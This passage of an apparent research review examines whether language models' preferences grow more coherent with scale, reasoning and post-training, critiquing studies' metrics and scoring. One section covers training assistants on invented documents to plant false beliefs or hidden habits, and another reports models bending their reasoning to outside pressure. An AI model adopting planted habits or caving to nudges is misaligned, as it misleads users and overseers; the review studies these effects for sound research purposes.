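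A third experiment makes misreading less plausible. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures to Celsius, or writing 5 or 10 crossword clues. More capable models showed a larger gap between tedious and creative tasks in how often they chose the shorter version. The correlation between capability and this gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned, and a non-significant 0.58 among the nine that never did. The weaker models are unlikely to have missed that one version was twice as long. But a habit of choosing by position could still have pulled their choices toward 50-50 and hidden part of the gap.

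The pattern of agreement between models raises a more serious problem. If all models share one ranking and the weak ones just report it less accurately, weak models should agree more with strong models than with each other. In the earlier example of noisy measurements, two weak models correlated at 0.4 and two strong ones at 0.9. By the same reasoning, a weak model and a strong one should correlate at $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.6$.

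On the work tasks, Wang and colleagues found the opposite: weaker models resembled other weaker models more closely. They suggest that weak and strong models may have had different kinds of training, or that some preferences emerge with capability. Shared misunderstandings among weak models could also produce this pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that stronger models are not just giving a clearer version of the same ranking.

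### What should disappear when models answer well

If models have only become better at answering questions, their consistency should improve as much on factual comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger, as on comparisons of value. For a fair test, the two sets of questions would need to be equally easy to read, and the models' answers to them equally uncertain at the start. A larger gain on value comparisons would then point to something beyond better answering.

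The gain should also vanish once researchers control for position and comprehension. They could ask each question in both orders to estimate the lean toward one position, and leave out outcomes that a model can't accurately explain in its own words. Small models should then form about as few cycles as large ones on all kinds of outcomes, as they nearly did with portfolios.

Finally, the subject of a question should make little difference. Long or confusing descriptions should produce larger gains than short, clear ones, whether they concern moral dilemmas, money or household objects. If equally readable questions showed much larger gains when values conflict, better answering would not fully explain the gains.

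## Does reasoning make preferences more coherent?

Turning reasoning mode on and off in a single model avoids most of the problems with comparing small models with large ones. Ajayi and colleagues did this with six models, using a stricter test of coherence than Mazeika and colleagues used.

### Seven versions of one outcome

If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it recognizes the improvement but picks B anyway, its preferences form a cycle.

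To test for this, the researchers started with the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They excluded those that vary only in amount, such as sums of money, and those that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. For each of the rest, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 identified the property that makes the outcome good or bad and wrote a ladder of seven versions from worst to best, with the original outcome fourth. The researchers told the model to vary quality, such as a poor generator and an excellent one, and not number, such as one generator and five.

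Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked 146 ladders. The researchers kept a ladder if GPT-5.5 nearly always picked the better of two steps, put all seven steps, shuffled, in the right order, and found no strong evidence that the steps changed anything besides the intended property. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The last check was lenient, since only 9 of the 146 ladders passed it outright and the researchers also passed 115 whose results were inconclusive.

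Each model compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements about other outcomes. With 20 answers per pair, as in *Utility Engineering*, this comes to about 420,000 answers per model. For one ladder and one comparison statement, the result is a curve of seven win rates, where $p_1$ is how often the model picked the worst step over the statement and $p_7$ how often it picked the best. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

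$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

For example, win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% pass. If the fifth were 48% instead of 65%, the curve would fail because the model would pick the fifth step slightly less often than the fourth. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass.

### Larger models did not score higher

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3%, the larger Mini scored 54.1%, and the standard model, the largest of the three, scored 41.3%. Mini also scored highest of the three with reasoning. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

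Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. They did not test this. Results from three models from one company cannot rule out a trend across a wider range of models, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

### What changed with reasoning on

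The table shows each measure without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Monotonic curves (%) | Curves with a clear upward trend (%) | Ladders ordered without a mistake (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 → 58.2 | 86.1 → 76.8 | 24 → 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 → 74.3 | 82.3 → 70.0 | 56 → 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.2 → 66.3 | 70 → 85 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 → 74.0 | 89.6 → 74.3 | 47 → 20 |
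| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 80.1 | 63.5 → 58.0 | 74 → 72 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 75.8 | 63 → 49 |

A curve has a clear upward trend if a statistical test finds that the model tended to pick better steps more often, even if the curve dips somewhere. The last column shows the number of ladders on which a model always picked the better step in a separate test, where it compared the steps directly with each other.

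Reasoning raised the monotonicity score in five of the six models, but the large gains were all in the GPT-5.4 family. The other three models changed by +2.1, +4.1 and −8.8 points, a slight fall on average. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale for coherence, but their evidence comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4.

When reasoning was on, the researchers also limited GPT-5.4's replies to 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other models. OpenAI's limits normally include hidden reasoning, so the model may sometimes have run out of tokens before it answered. The researchers left out replies they could not read, which could have tilted the results toward questions that GPT-5.4 answered with little reasoning.

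The prompt also changed with the reasoning setting. It instructed models to reply with only a letter when reasoning was off and to take their time when it was on, so the gains can't be attributed to reasoning alone. All six models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may respond to reasoning differently.

### A flat curve also passes

A flat curve passes the monotonicity test because it never falls. Sometimes the curve should be flat, since any version of a pleasant outcome should beat an asteroid impact every time. But a model with no preferences can also pass. A model that always picks the first option would have a win rate of exactly 50% at every step and would score 100%.

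The share of curves with a clear upward trend fell in all six models when reasoning was on, so some of the gain in monotonicity could come from curves becoming flatter. Ajayi and colleagues describe the average curves of Opus 4.6 as notably flat with and without reasoning.

The published percentages limit how much flattening could explain. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves were monotonic, but only 58.0% had a clear upward trend. At least 22.1% were therefore monotonic without a clear trend, up from at least 12.5% with reasoning off. That increase is larger than the model's whole gain of 4.1 points, so flatter curves may account for all of the gain.

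Flattening cannot explain all of Nano's gain. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its curves were monotonic and 76.8% had a clear trend. These add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the curves must have had both properties. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% could have had both. For Mini and the standard GPT-5.4, the figures don't show whether flattening explains the whole gain.

A model's curves can be flatter because it follows a firm rule. If it decided every comparison by putting people before money, for example, it would pick the same side however good or bad the step was. The test cannot distinguish this model from one that has stopped responding to differences of degree.

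Another of the researchers' tests has a similar problem. They fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. The formula uses the step and how hard each comparison statement is to beat. Predictions improved with reasoning in all six models, including GLM-4.5, so the models' choices became more regular. But predictions can improve even if the model ignores the steps, because a statement that always wins is easy to predict. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the steps shuffled. Reasoning increased the real predictions' advantage over the shuffled ones in four models and reduced it in GPT-5.4 Mini and Nemotron.

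### Telling the steps apart

Ajayi and colleagues argue that confusion about the order of the steps cannot explain the failures, because models picked the better step in 91% to 99% of direct comparisons. But one mistake is enough to spoil a curve, and a model with a high average can still make mistakes on many ladders. Without reasoning, Nano was right in 95.8% of direct comparisons but completed only 24 of the 100 ladders without a mistake. With reasoning, it completed 64 without a mistake.

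Changes in this count were correlated with changes in monotonicity (about 0.92 across the six models). Nano improved the most on both measures, followed by Mini, while GLM-4.5 got worse on both. Nemotron is the main exception, because with reasoning on it made mistakes on many more ladders but its curves were slightly more monotonic.

This correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six models, and a general drop in careless answers could cause both changes. Still, we would expect this pattern if reasoning mainly helped models read and compare similar descriptions. Picking the better of two versions of the same outcome does not require a model to resolve a conflict between values, so compressing its values should not help much.

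### Does reasoning reveal a ranking or create one?

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning reveals structure a model already has rather than creating it. They compare reasoning to attention, which brings existing knowledge to bear on a question. They argue that if reasoning built coherence, it would help most where coherence was lowest, but across subjects they found that it helped most where coherence was already high. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 went from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, already its best category, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

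Across models, though, the pattern reverses. Nano had the lowest score without reasoning and improved the most with it, while GLM-4.5 had the highest and got worse. By the researchers' own logic, this would suggest that reasoning creates coherence. The pattern may be partly because a model that starts at 80% has less room to improve than one that starts at 25%.

The evidence on individual subjects is also limited. The set has 29 ladders on US politics and 15 on personal finances, but four on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion. Each ladder produces 30 curves, so GPT-5.4's gain on religion was from two passing curves out of 30 to three. The category averages compare nine model versions without reasoning with seven that had it, and some models appear in only one group.

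Even with better data, the size of the gains would not show whether reasoning creates coherence or reveals a ranking the model already had. Reasoning could create coherence only on subjects where a model has clear concepts, in which case the gains would be largest where coherence was already high. It could also reveal a hidden ranking, with the largest gains where careless answers had obscured it most. The results on religion and personal freedom count slightly against value systematization, which predicts the largest gains where intuitions clash.

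### Different values or steadier ones

A model can become more coherent by following its existing ranking more reliably or by adopting a different one. Comparing its answers with and without reasoning helps distinguish the two.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which tested 100 moral scenarios, turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, since verdicts also varied across repeated runs in the same mode on up to 7% of scenarios. The ethical framework the models said they were using changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, so reasoning seems to have affected their explanations more than their decisions.

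The study also checked whether verdicts changed with details such as a person's race, religion or occupation, using ten scenarios with three versions each. DeepSeek was inconsistent on three scenarios without reasoning and one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and the other two models stayed at one. But on ten pairs of reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each went from no inconsistencies to one. These results suggest that verdicts are slightly steadier with reasoning, but the evidence comes from a handful of scenarios.

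With reasoning on, the five models also agreed more on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. The average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement without reasoning. Random changes alone would tend to increase agreement on such scenarios and reduce it on those where the models had been unanimous. In four of the 79 unanimous scenarios, one model did disagree with the others once reasoning was on.

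Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured values with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, tradition and benevolence. They then compared direct answers with those given when the same questions ended with the instruction "Let's think step by step".

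Averaged over models, the scores changed little, with the largest increases being 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement. If none of the ten scores moved by more than 0.056, the whole profile moved by at most 0.18, whereas the average distance between people is 0.527. Individual models could have shifted more if their changes partly cancelled out in the average. Zhang and colleagues interpret the shift as a move toward tradition and self-enhancement, but the score for power, one of the main self-enhancement values in Schwartz's scheme, fell slightly.

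The researchers also measured how much the models' answers changed when the questions included different situations, such as economic hardship or pressure from a superior. With written reasoning, this overall sensitivity fell from 1.58 to 1.39. The paper reports this as an 8% drop, but its own figures give 12%, consistent with the ratio of 0.88 it reports elsewhere. Reasoning made the answers steadier in most respects. Sensitivity to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to risk in the community rose by 13%.

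*Utility Engineering* provides the clearest case of reasoning changing a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues estimated exchange rates between lives, meaning how many lives in one country a model treats as worth one life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika said that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason first, and compared this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgments.

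A model that always treated one life as worth 20 others could have a perfectly consistent ranking, so an exchange rate closer to 1 doesn't make preferences more coherent. The change could also come from the model understanding the question differently when it reasons. A critic pointed out that the prompts asked which piece of news a model would prefer. News that someone in the United States has been saved from malaria also implies that the person caught a disease that is rare there, which makes it worse news than it first appears. A model that reasons might instead take the question to be about the worth of a life and answer that all lives count equally.

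A model's apparent values can also change with the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five families of small models on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking food without asking. In the short format, the models only chose an action, and the researchers estimated which values best explained the choices. In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. The value rankings from the two formats were only weakly correlated.

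Post-training only slightly improved the match between formats. Rankings based on five arguments also differed from those based on ten or twenty. However, the long answers were lists of arguments, and the models did not use them to reach a decision. The researchers also calculated the rankings differently in the two formats, which would lower the correlation even if the models' values stayed the same. The study shows that a value profile depends on how researchers obtain it, but it provides little evidence about how reasoning affects a choice.

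### Does longer reasoning help?

If reasoning makes answers more consistent, we might expect more of it to help further. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that longer reasoning often went with less consistent errors. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same mistake made every time, and variance, which is mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

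$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions. Incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Hard questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though their accuracy was similar.

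The longest attempts at reasoning were the least consistent, but giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence somewhat. Both results could hold if a long attempt is often a sign that the model is stuck or keeps changing its answer. Extra room to reason could then still help on average.

The measure can also rise when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose reasoning reduces a model's squared bias from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its answers now vary half as much, but incoherence rises from 25% to 50% because its systematic error fell even more. The measure also applies only to questions with a right answer, which most preferences don't have. The open-ended safety questions are more relevant here. For these, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, and the variation again grew with the length of the reasoning. Sonnet 4 gave a different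 answer almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

Outside pressure can also change a model's answer by distorting its reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined the reasoning of models that gave in to a nudge, such as a claim that an authority or most people favored a certain answer. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion in about 35% of cases, but the model still gave the other answer. On moral questions, this happened in only 16% of cases. In 82%, the nudge had distorted the reasoning itself, so the model argued for the answer the nudge favored. A model that reasons like this would sound consistent within each answer but could contradict itself when the pressure changed. Liu and colleagues' models may have done something similar when they reasoned toward confident answers on different sides of survey questions.

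### What a gain in coherence could mean

When reasoning makes a model's choices more coherent, the model may have reduced several values to a principle, understood the options better, or remembered a rule it learned in training.

The first possibility requires the written reasoning to affect the choice. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, provides some evidence that it does. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text arguing for the opposite side, 81% to 92% of its choices changed. When they used expert-written reasoning that agreed with the model, only 1% to 9% did. So models do follow written reasoning, at least when someone else wrote it. But they would follow an argument made up for one case as well as a general principle, and only a principle used across many cases would make their choices coherent.

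Risky choices come closest to showing such a principle. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on choices between gambles. The reasoning models tended to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. They were insensitive to the order of the options and to whether they were described as gains or losses. Ordinary conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to both.

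Maximizing expected payoff is a single rule that settles every choice between gambles, as we would expect from value systematization. But it's also a textbook method, so a model that has practiced mathematics can apply it without any change in its values. Ge and colleagues' comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference. Reasoning models could also be less sensitive to the order of the options simply because they understand the options better. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio tests suggest that asking an ordinary model to explain itself may not have the same effect.

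Models are most likely to recall an answer when a moral question is familiar. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* acknowledges that its trolley problems and other classic cases are almost certainly in the models' training data, so the models may have agreed because they had memorized the usual answer. Reasoning could help a model recognize a question and remember the accepted rule. Recall could also explain why exchange rates shifted toward 1, since the idea that all lives have equal worth is common in human writing and in the behavior developers train for.

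*Principled Under Pressure* measured part of this effect. Compared with the non-moral task, moral reasoning cut the choices that went against a model's own judgment by about 70% in Llama 3.1 and 28% in Olmo 3. About a third of the effect in Olmo 3 came from naming the relevant norm without reasoning about it. The other two thirds came with the reasoning. However, Olmo 3 rarely finished reasoning within its limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers had to force a decision. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, the decision stayed the same in 12.

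## Is the coherence already there before post-training?

*Utility Engineering* compared only post-trained models, so it could not show whether their coherence existed before post-training. Tests on base models should help, because the four explanations imply different results.

If the coherence comes from imitation, a base model should already rank most outcomes much as its post-trained version does. If it comes from narrowing, decisiveness should jump during SFT or DPO. If models have only become better at answering the question, a base model should look incoherent mainly because it hasn't learned to treat two lettered options as a question, and most of the gain in coherence should come after a little SFT has taught it the format.

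Value systematization makes a less definite prediction. Pre-training could compress a base model's picture of what people value, so some coherence could appear before post-training. But if reasoning does the compressing, coherence should rise most when developers train a model to reason, and a reasoning model should be more coherent than a closely related model that answers directly.

Base models are hard to test. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the base models nearly always picked the first option, which would hide almost any preference ranking.

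### Base models that seemed more consistent

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared base and chat models before the debate about utility functions began. It examined whether a model keeps the same stance on a topic when the question changes.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics. Some topics were controversial in the United States, China, Germany or Japan, and others, such as Thanksgiving, were not. Each answer counted as supportive, opposed or, occasionally, neutral. The researchers compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question and across related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They also compared its multiple-choice answers with its open-ended ones, and its answers across up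 to four languages.

For the multiple-choice questions, they read the probability of each option directly. They then found the central answer for each topic and measured how far the answers lay from it. A score of 0 means the answers were identical. With two possible stances, the highest score is about 0.46, which a model gets if it is certain of one stance on half the questions and certain of the opposite on the rest. The table shows the scores across related questions on US topics in English.

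| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People (84) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base model. The older Llama 2 and Yi models showed the same pattern, both across related questions and across paraphrases. Llama 3's chat version, however, was more consistent than its base model across paraphrases.

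The chat model's score also varied much more by topic. It was about 0 for women's rights and about 0.4 for euthanasia, compared with roughly 0.1 and 0.2 for the base model. People's scores varied similarly. Chat models were generally more consistent on uncontroversial topics, by a factor of more than two for Llama 3 but only about 17% for GPT-4o.

We would expect models that imitate human writing to be more consistent about Thanksgiving than about euthanasia, since writers agree more about Thanksgiving. But the wording of the questions could produce part of the gap. Answering "yes" meant supporting the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial US questions and only 65% of the controversial ones. A model with a habit of answering "yes" would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics even if it had no stance on any topic. Moore and colleagues also point out that someone can reasonably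 answer related questions differently, because they may oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

### How weak commitment can look like consistency

A base model could get a good score on this test just by never committing itself. The distance between an answer $P$ and the central answer $C$ comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of them with their midpoint $M$:

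$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + C)$$

The paper prints the formula without the square root, but its limit of 0.46 matches the version with one.

Suppose a model gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of euthanasia on half the questions and 2 to 1 against it on the other half. The side it takes could not be less consistent, yet it scores 0.12, the same as the average for base Llama 3. If post-training then raises all its odds to the sixth power, as in the earlier examples of sharpening, the odds become 64 to 1 and the score rises to 0.43, although the model still favors the same side on each question. A model that is certain of every answer and takes the same side on four questions out of five scores about 0.27, which is much worse than the first model's 0.12, even though it takes the same side more often.

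Sharpening could also explain why the chat model's scores varied so much between topics. If the base model leans the same way on every question about women's rights, sharpening pushes all the answers toward the same certainty and the differences disappear, which would fit the fall in Llama 3's score on that topic from about 0.1 to 0. If the base model leans one way on some questions about euthanasia and the other way on others, sharpening drives the answers apart, which would fit the rise from about 0.2 to 0.4.

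The comparison with people has the same weakness. Each person gave a definite answer, which the researchers recorded as complete certainty, so people could not express uncertainty. It would help to know how often each model's more probable answer switched from one option to the other, which does not depend on the model's confidence.

The base models' scores could therefore reflect either real consistency or mild, shifting leanings. The result for women's rights suggests that commitment matters, since the chat model took a firm and steady position on that topic and the base model was less consistent.

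### One base model on the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, in their test with ladders of better and worse outcomes. The table compares the base model with the post-trained version answering without reasoning.

| Measure | GLM-4.5 Base | GLM-4.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic curves | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Fit of the best steady trend (R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
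| Curves with a clear upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |
| Ladders where the step helps predict choices | 99% | 98% |
| Quality of those predictions (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 |

AUC is the chance that the prediction formula gives a higher probability to a choice the ladder outcome won than to one it lost, so guessing would score 0.5. The base model came last of the 16 model versions on both monotonic curves and AUC, but second on the fit of a steady trend and first on the share of ladders where the step carried information. It seems to have responded to how good an outcome was on almost every ladder, though its curves usually had a dip.

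However, the two versions were scored differently. The researchers used the exact probabilities of the letters for the base model. For the others, they collected 20 answers per comparison, ten with the options in each order, at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. The ten answers in each order are therefore usually identical, so most win rates are 0, 0.5 or 1.

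Win rates with only three common values often stay level from one step to the next, which the test allows. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so the base model had to improve at all six steps to pass. Suppose its probabilities of choosing the seven versions of an outcome are 56, 61, 60, 66, 71, 70 and 75%. This curve fails because it dips twice by one percentage point. At temperature 0, a model with the same probabilities and no position bias would pick the ladder outcome every time, giving a flat curve at 100%, which passes. If the model also favored the first option strongly enough to turn an even choice into 65-35, its win rates would be 50% for the first three versions and 100% for the rest, which also passes.

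If post-training only sharpened the base model's choices, the exact probabilities would still contain the dips, and the post-trained model would pass 10.1% of its curves if it were scored like the base model. The gap between 10.1% and 79.5% could therefore come largely from the difference in scoring. The published figures do not show how much of the gap would remain if both models were scored the same way.

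The scoring also makes the base model look better on R², which measures how well a steady trend fits. A dip of one percentage point barely lowers R², but a drop from 1 to 0.5, the smallest common drop in the sampled answers, lowers it a lot.

It is also unclear whether the base model's trend runs upward or downward. The R² in the table comes from whichever fits better, a rising or a falling curve, and the paper's appendix calls the base model's trend strong but "wrongly-directed". Yet 87.4% of its curves passed a test that counts only upward trends. The prediction test can't settle this, because a model that reliably preferred the worse versions would pass it too. The monotonic curves suggest that at least some trends run upward, since seven different probabilities in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 curves. The researchers lacked the hardware to check whether the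 base model could tell the steps apart in direct comparisons, as the other models mostly could.

On the project's website, Ajayi and colleagues say the result strongly supports the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which post-training selects. But a fixed mixture of coherent characters should pass the test. If every character becomes more likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves, their average probability of choosing it also rises. For that average to dip, the characters must be incoherent, the model must predict them imperfectly, or the wording of each step must change which characters the model expects. The last possibility fits the persona account quite well, but so does ordinary prediction error.

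### What further training damages

More evidence comes from training assistants on new material and measuring the effect on their preferences. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* studied the common technique of training a finished assistant on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, to give it a false belief or a hidden habit. Ideally, researchers would add the documents before post-training, but then they would have to repeat post-training after every change.

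The researchers trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant. They compared this shortcut with training the assistant on the documents directly.

They measured decisiveness by fitting a Thurstonian model to choices among 500 items and averaging

$$100 \times |2P - 1|$$

over pairs, where $P$ is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. A score of 0 means that every choice is a coin toss, and 100 means that every choice is certain.

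| Assistant and what the documents taught | Unmodified | Trained on documents directly | Change learned on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, hidden habits | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hidden habits | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one hidden habit | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 |

For Qwen3-14B with a hidden habit, these scores correspond to a drop in average confidence from about 83% to 67% with direct training, and to 72% when the change was learned on the base model. The habits included self-promotion and concern for animal welfare, and the first two rows show averages over four of them.

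The researchers suspect that direct training interferes with the post-training that made the model coherent. A change learned on the base model never interacts with that post-training, so it does less harm. If pre-training alone had made the preferences firm, it would be hard to explain why training the post-trained weights on the same documents does so much more damage.

Alternatively, the change learned on the base model may just be weaker. Llama 3.3 showed the hidden habits much less strongly with this method, scoring 42.5 out of 100 instead of 74.6. For the false facts, though, the researchers also stopped the direct training early, when the assistant held the beliefs about as strongly as in the other method. Its decisiveness was still only 33.1, compared with 60.1.

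Direct training may have made the assistants worse at answering questions, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Training them directly on the false facts lowered their average score on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use from 78.9 to 63.6, while the other method left it at 78.1. An assistant that misreads more questions will look less decisive even if its ranking of preferences hasn't changed.

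The measure of decisiveness comes from Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026. The team tested models that other researchers had altered to study particular faults or personalities. Among ordinary models, the more capable ones in each family were more decisive, though the pattern was less regular among the strongest models of different families. Almost all the altered models were less decisive than the assistants they started from. These included models trained to act as poetic or loving characters through DPO followed by SFT, and models with emergent misalignment.

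More post-training therefore doesn't always make a model more decisive. Training that normally makes answers more decisive can weaken preferences when the data are narrow. But the altered models also had trouble with basic formatting. One used its reasoning markers correctly in only 56% of cases, down from 100% before. A developer of that set of models replied that this was probably because the team had trained the Qwen versions with a new chat format that left out reasoning. Another commenter thought the decisiveness result might reflect a real effect but found the rest of the evidence for damage weak.

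### From one stage to the next

None of these studies reports decisiveness for an untouched base model. The closest comparison is another experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which trained Qwen3-14B-Base a little further on educational web pages and then gave it a light round of SFT on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. The resulting model's decisiveness was 17.6, which corresponds to an average confidence of 59%. The released Qwen3-14B, which has the same base model but far more post-training, scored 65.3.

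This counts against the idea that a model only has to learn how to answer. The lightly trained model scored 74.9% on MMLU, so it could usually pick the right answer from several lettered options, but it still had only weak preferences between outcomes. It satisfied only 45% of the exact instructions on a standard test, which may explain some of the gap. The rest is consistent with narrowing, since Liu and colleagues found that SFT alone left models unsure when the data were mixed, and that DPO and reinforcement learning made them confident.

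In the same paper, the researchers also traced the effects of document training across the training stages of Olmo 3 32B. At each of several stages, they trained a small add-on to the weights on documents about an AI system that cares about animal welfare. They then applied every add-on to the final model.

| Final model | Unmodified | Add-on from the base stage | Add-ons from SFT or later |
|---|---|---|---|
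| Olmo 3 Instruct | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9 to 44.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 33.2 | 35.3 | 18.0 to 21.6 |

Only the add-on from before post-training left decisiveness intact, including on the SFT and DPO versions of the models. Even an add-on from the SFT stage reduced it. Whatever document training disrupts therefore seems to be in place by the end of SFT. The lightly trained Qwen model had weak preferences, which fits this explanation only if the amount of SFT matters. The researchers note that their 200,000 examples are a fraction of what a released model gets.

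The two unmodified Olmo models share a base model, but the Think model, which learned to reason, is only about half as decisive as the other. If training on written reasoning compressed a model's values into its weights, we would expect the Think model to be more decisive. Narrowing does not obviously explain the difference either, because Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removed about two thirds of the variety from both kinds of Olmo 3 model. The format of the test may explain it. On a separate test of beliefs, the Think model did worse before the add-on than after it, and the researchers suspect a mismatch with how it uses its reasoning markers.

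Another experiment in the paper used 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models that a different team had trained, before post-training, on documents about a unified, written set of principles. This training did not make the models' preferences more decisive. After SFT, their decisiveness was 57, compared with 62 for models trained on ordinary text instead.

*Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows the smaller Olmo 3 7B from the base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It uses 43,960 requests that each put two values in conflict, such as sexual freedom and suitability for a young audience. Another model rated how strongly each reply favored either value, and the researchers combined the ratings into a ranking of 265 values.

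The ranking changed most during the SFT for direct answers and during DPO, less during the SFT on reasoning traces, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT raised safety-related values in the ranking, and DPO then lowered them, even though the developers had curated the data. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that a computer could check.

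These changes affect which values rank highest, and a model can reorder its values without becoming more or less coherent. But pure sharpening would have left the order unchanged, so post-training must have done more than sharpen. Much of the change may come from the model learning to refuse more often. The reply that best expressed a safety value was often a refusal, so this one habit would move dozens of values up the ranking together. But when the researchers rewrote the requests and sample replies to avoid refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together.

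### Why the results disagree

Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than chat models, while the ladder and decisiveness results suggest the opposite. Much of the conflict comes from how each test treats weak preferences. A model whose preferences are near 50-50 scores well when researchers measure how far its answers move, because the answers have little room to move, but it scores poorly on decisiveness by definition. On the ladders, its exact probabilities show small dips that would not appear in sampled answers from a model with firmer preferences.

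A base model would produce all these results if it had learned roughly which outcomes people consider better, with small errors, and leaned only slightly toward the better one in each pair. Its stances would shift little between related questions, most of its ladders would show a trend, and few of its curves would be free of dips. Post-training would then strengthen its leanings, including the mistaken ones. On this reading, the model gets much of the order in its preferences from imitating people, and post-training adds most of the confidence by narrowing its range of answers.

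The results also fit more complicated explanations. SFT could replace part of the base model's ranking, as the changes in Olmo's values suggest, and better instruction following could reveal preferences that were already there. The largest gap in the evidence comes from the ladders, which show only that GLM-4.5 Base responds to better and worse versions of the same outcome. Ranking hundreds of unrelated outcomes is much harder. A base model might know that an excellent generator is better than a poor one and still have no settled preference between a generator and a kayak.

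## Is there one set of values behind the answers, and does it guide action?

A model could have a stable preference between a generator and a kayak that is unrelated to its other preferences. If models had compressed their values into a few principles, a single ranking should explain nearly all their choices, apart from random noise, and they should act on that ranking when an outcome depends on their work. A model that imitates many writers could instead switch between several rankings, and one that has only learned to answer questions well might not act on its answers.

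### A stricter condition than having no cycles

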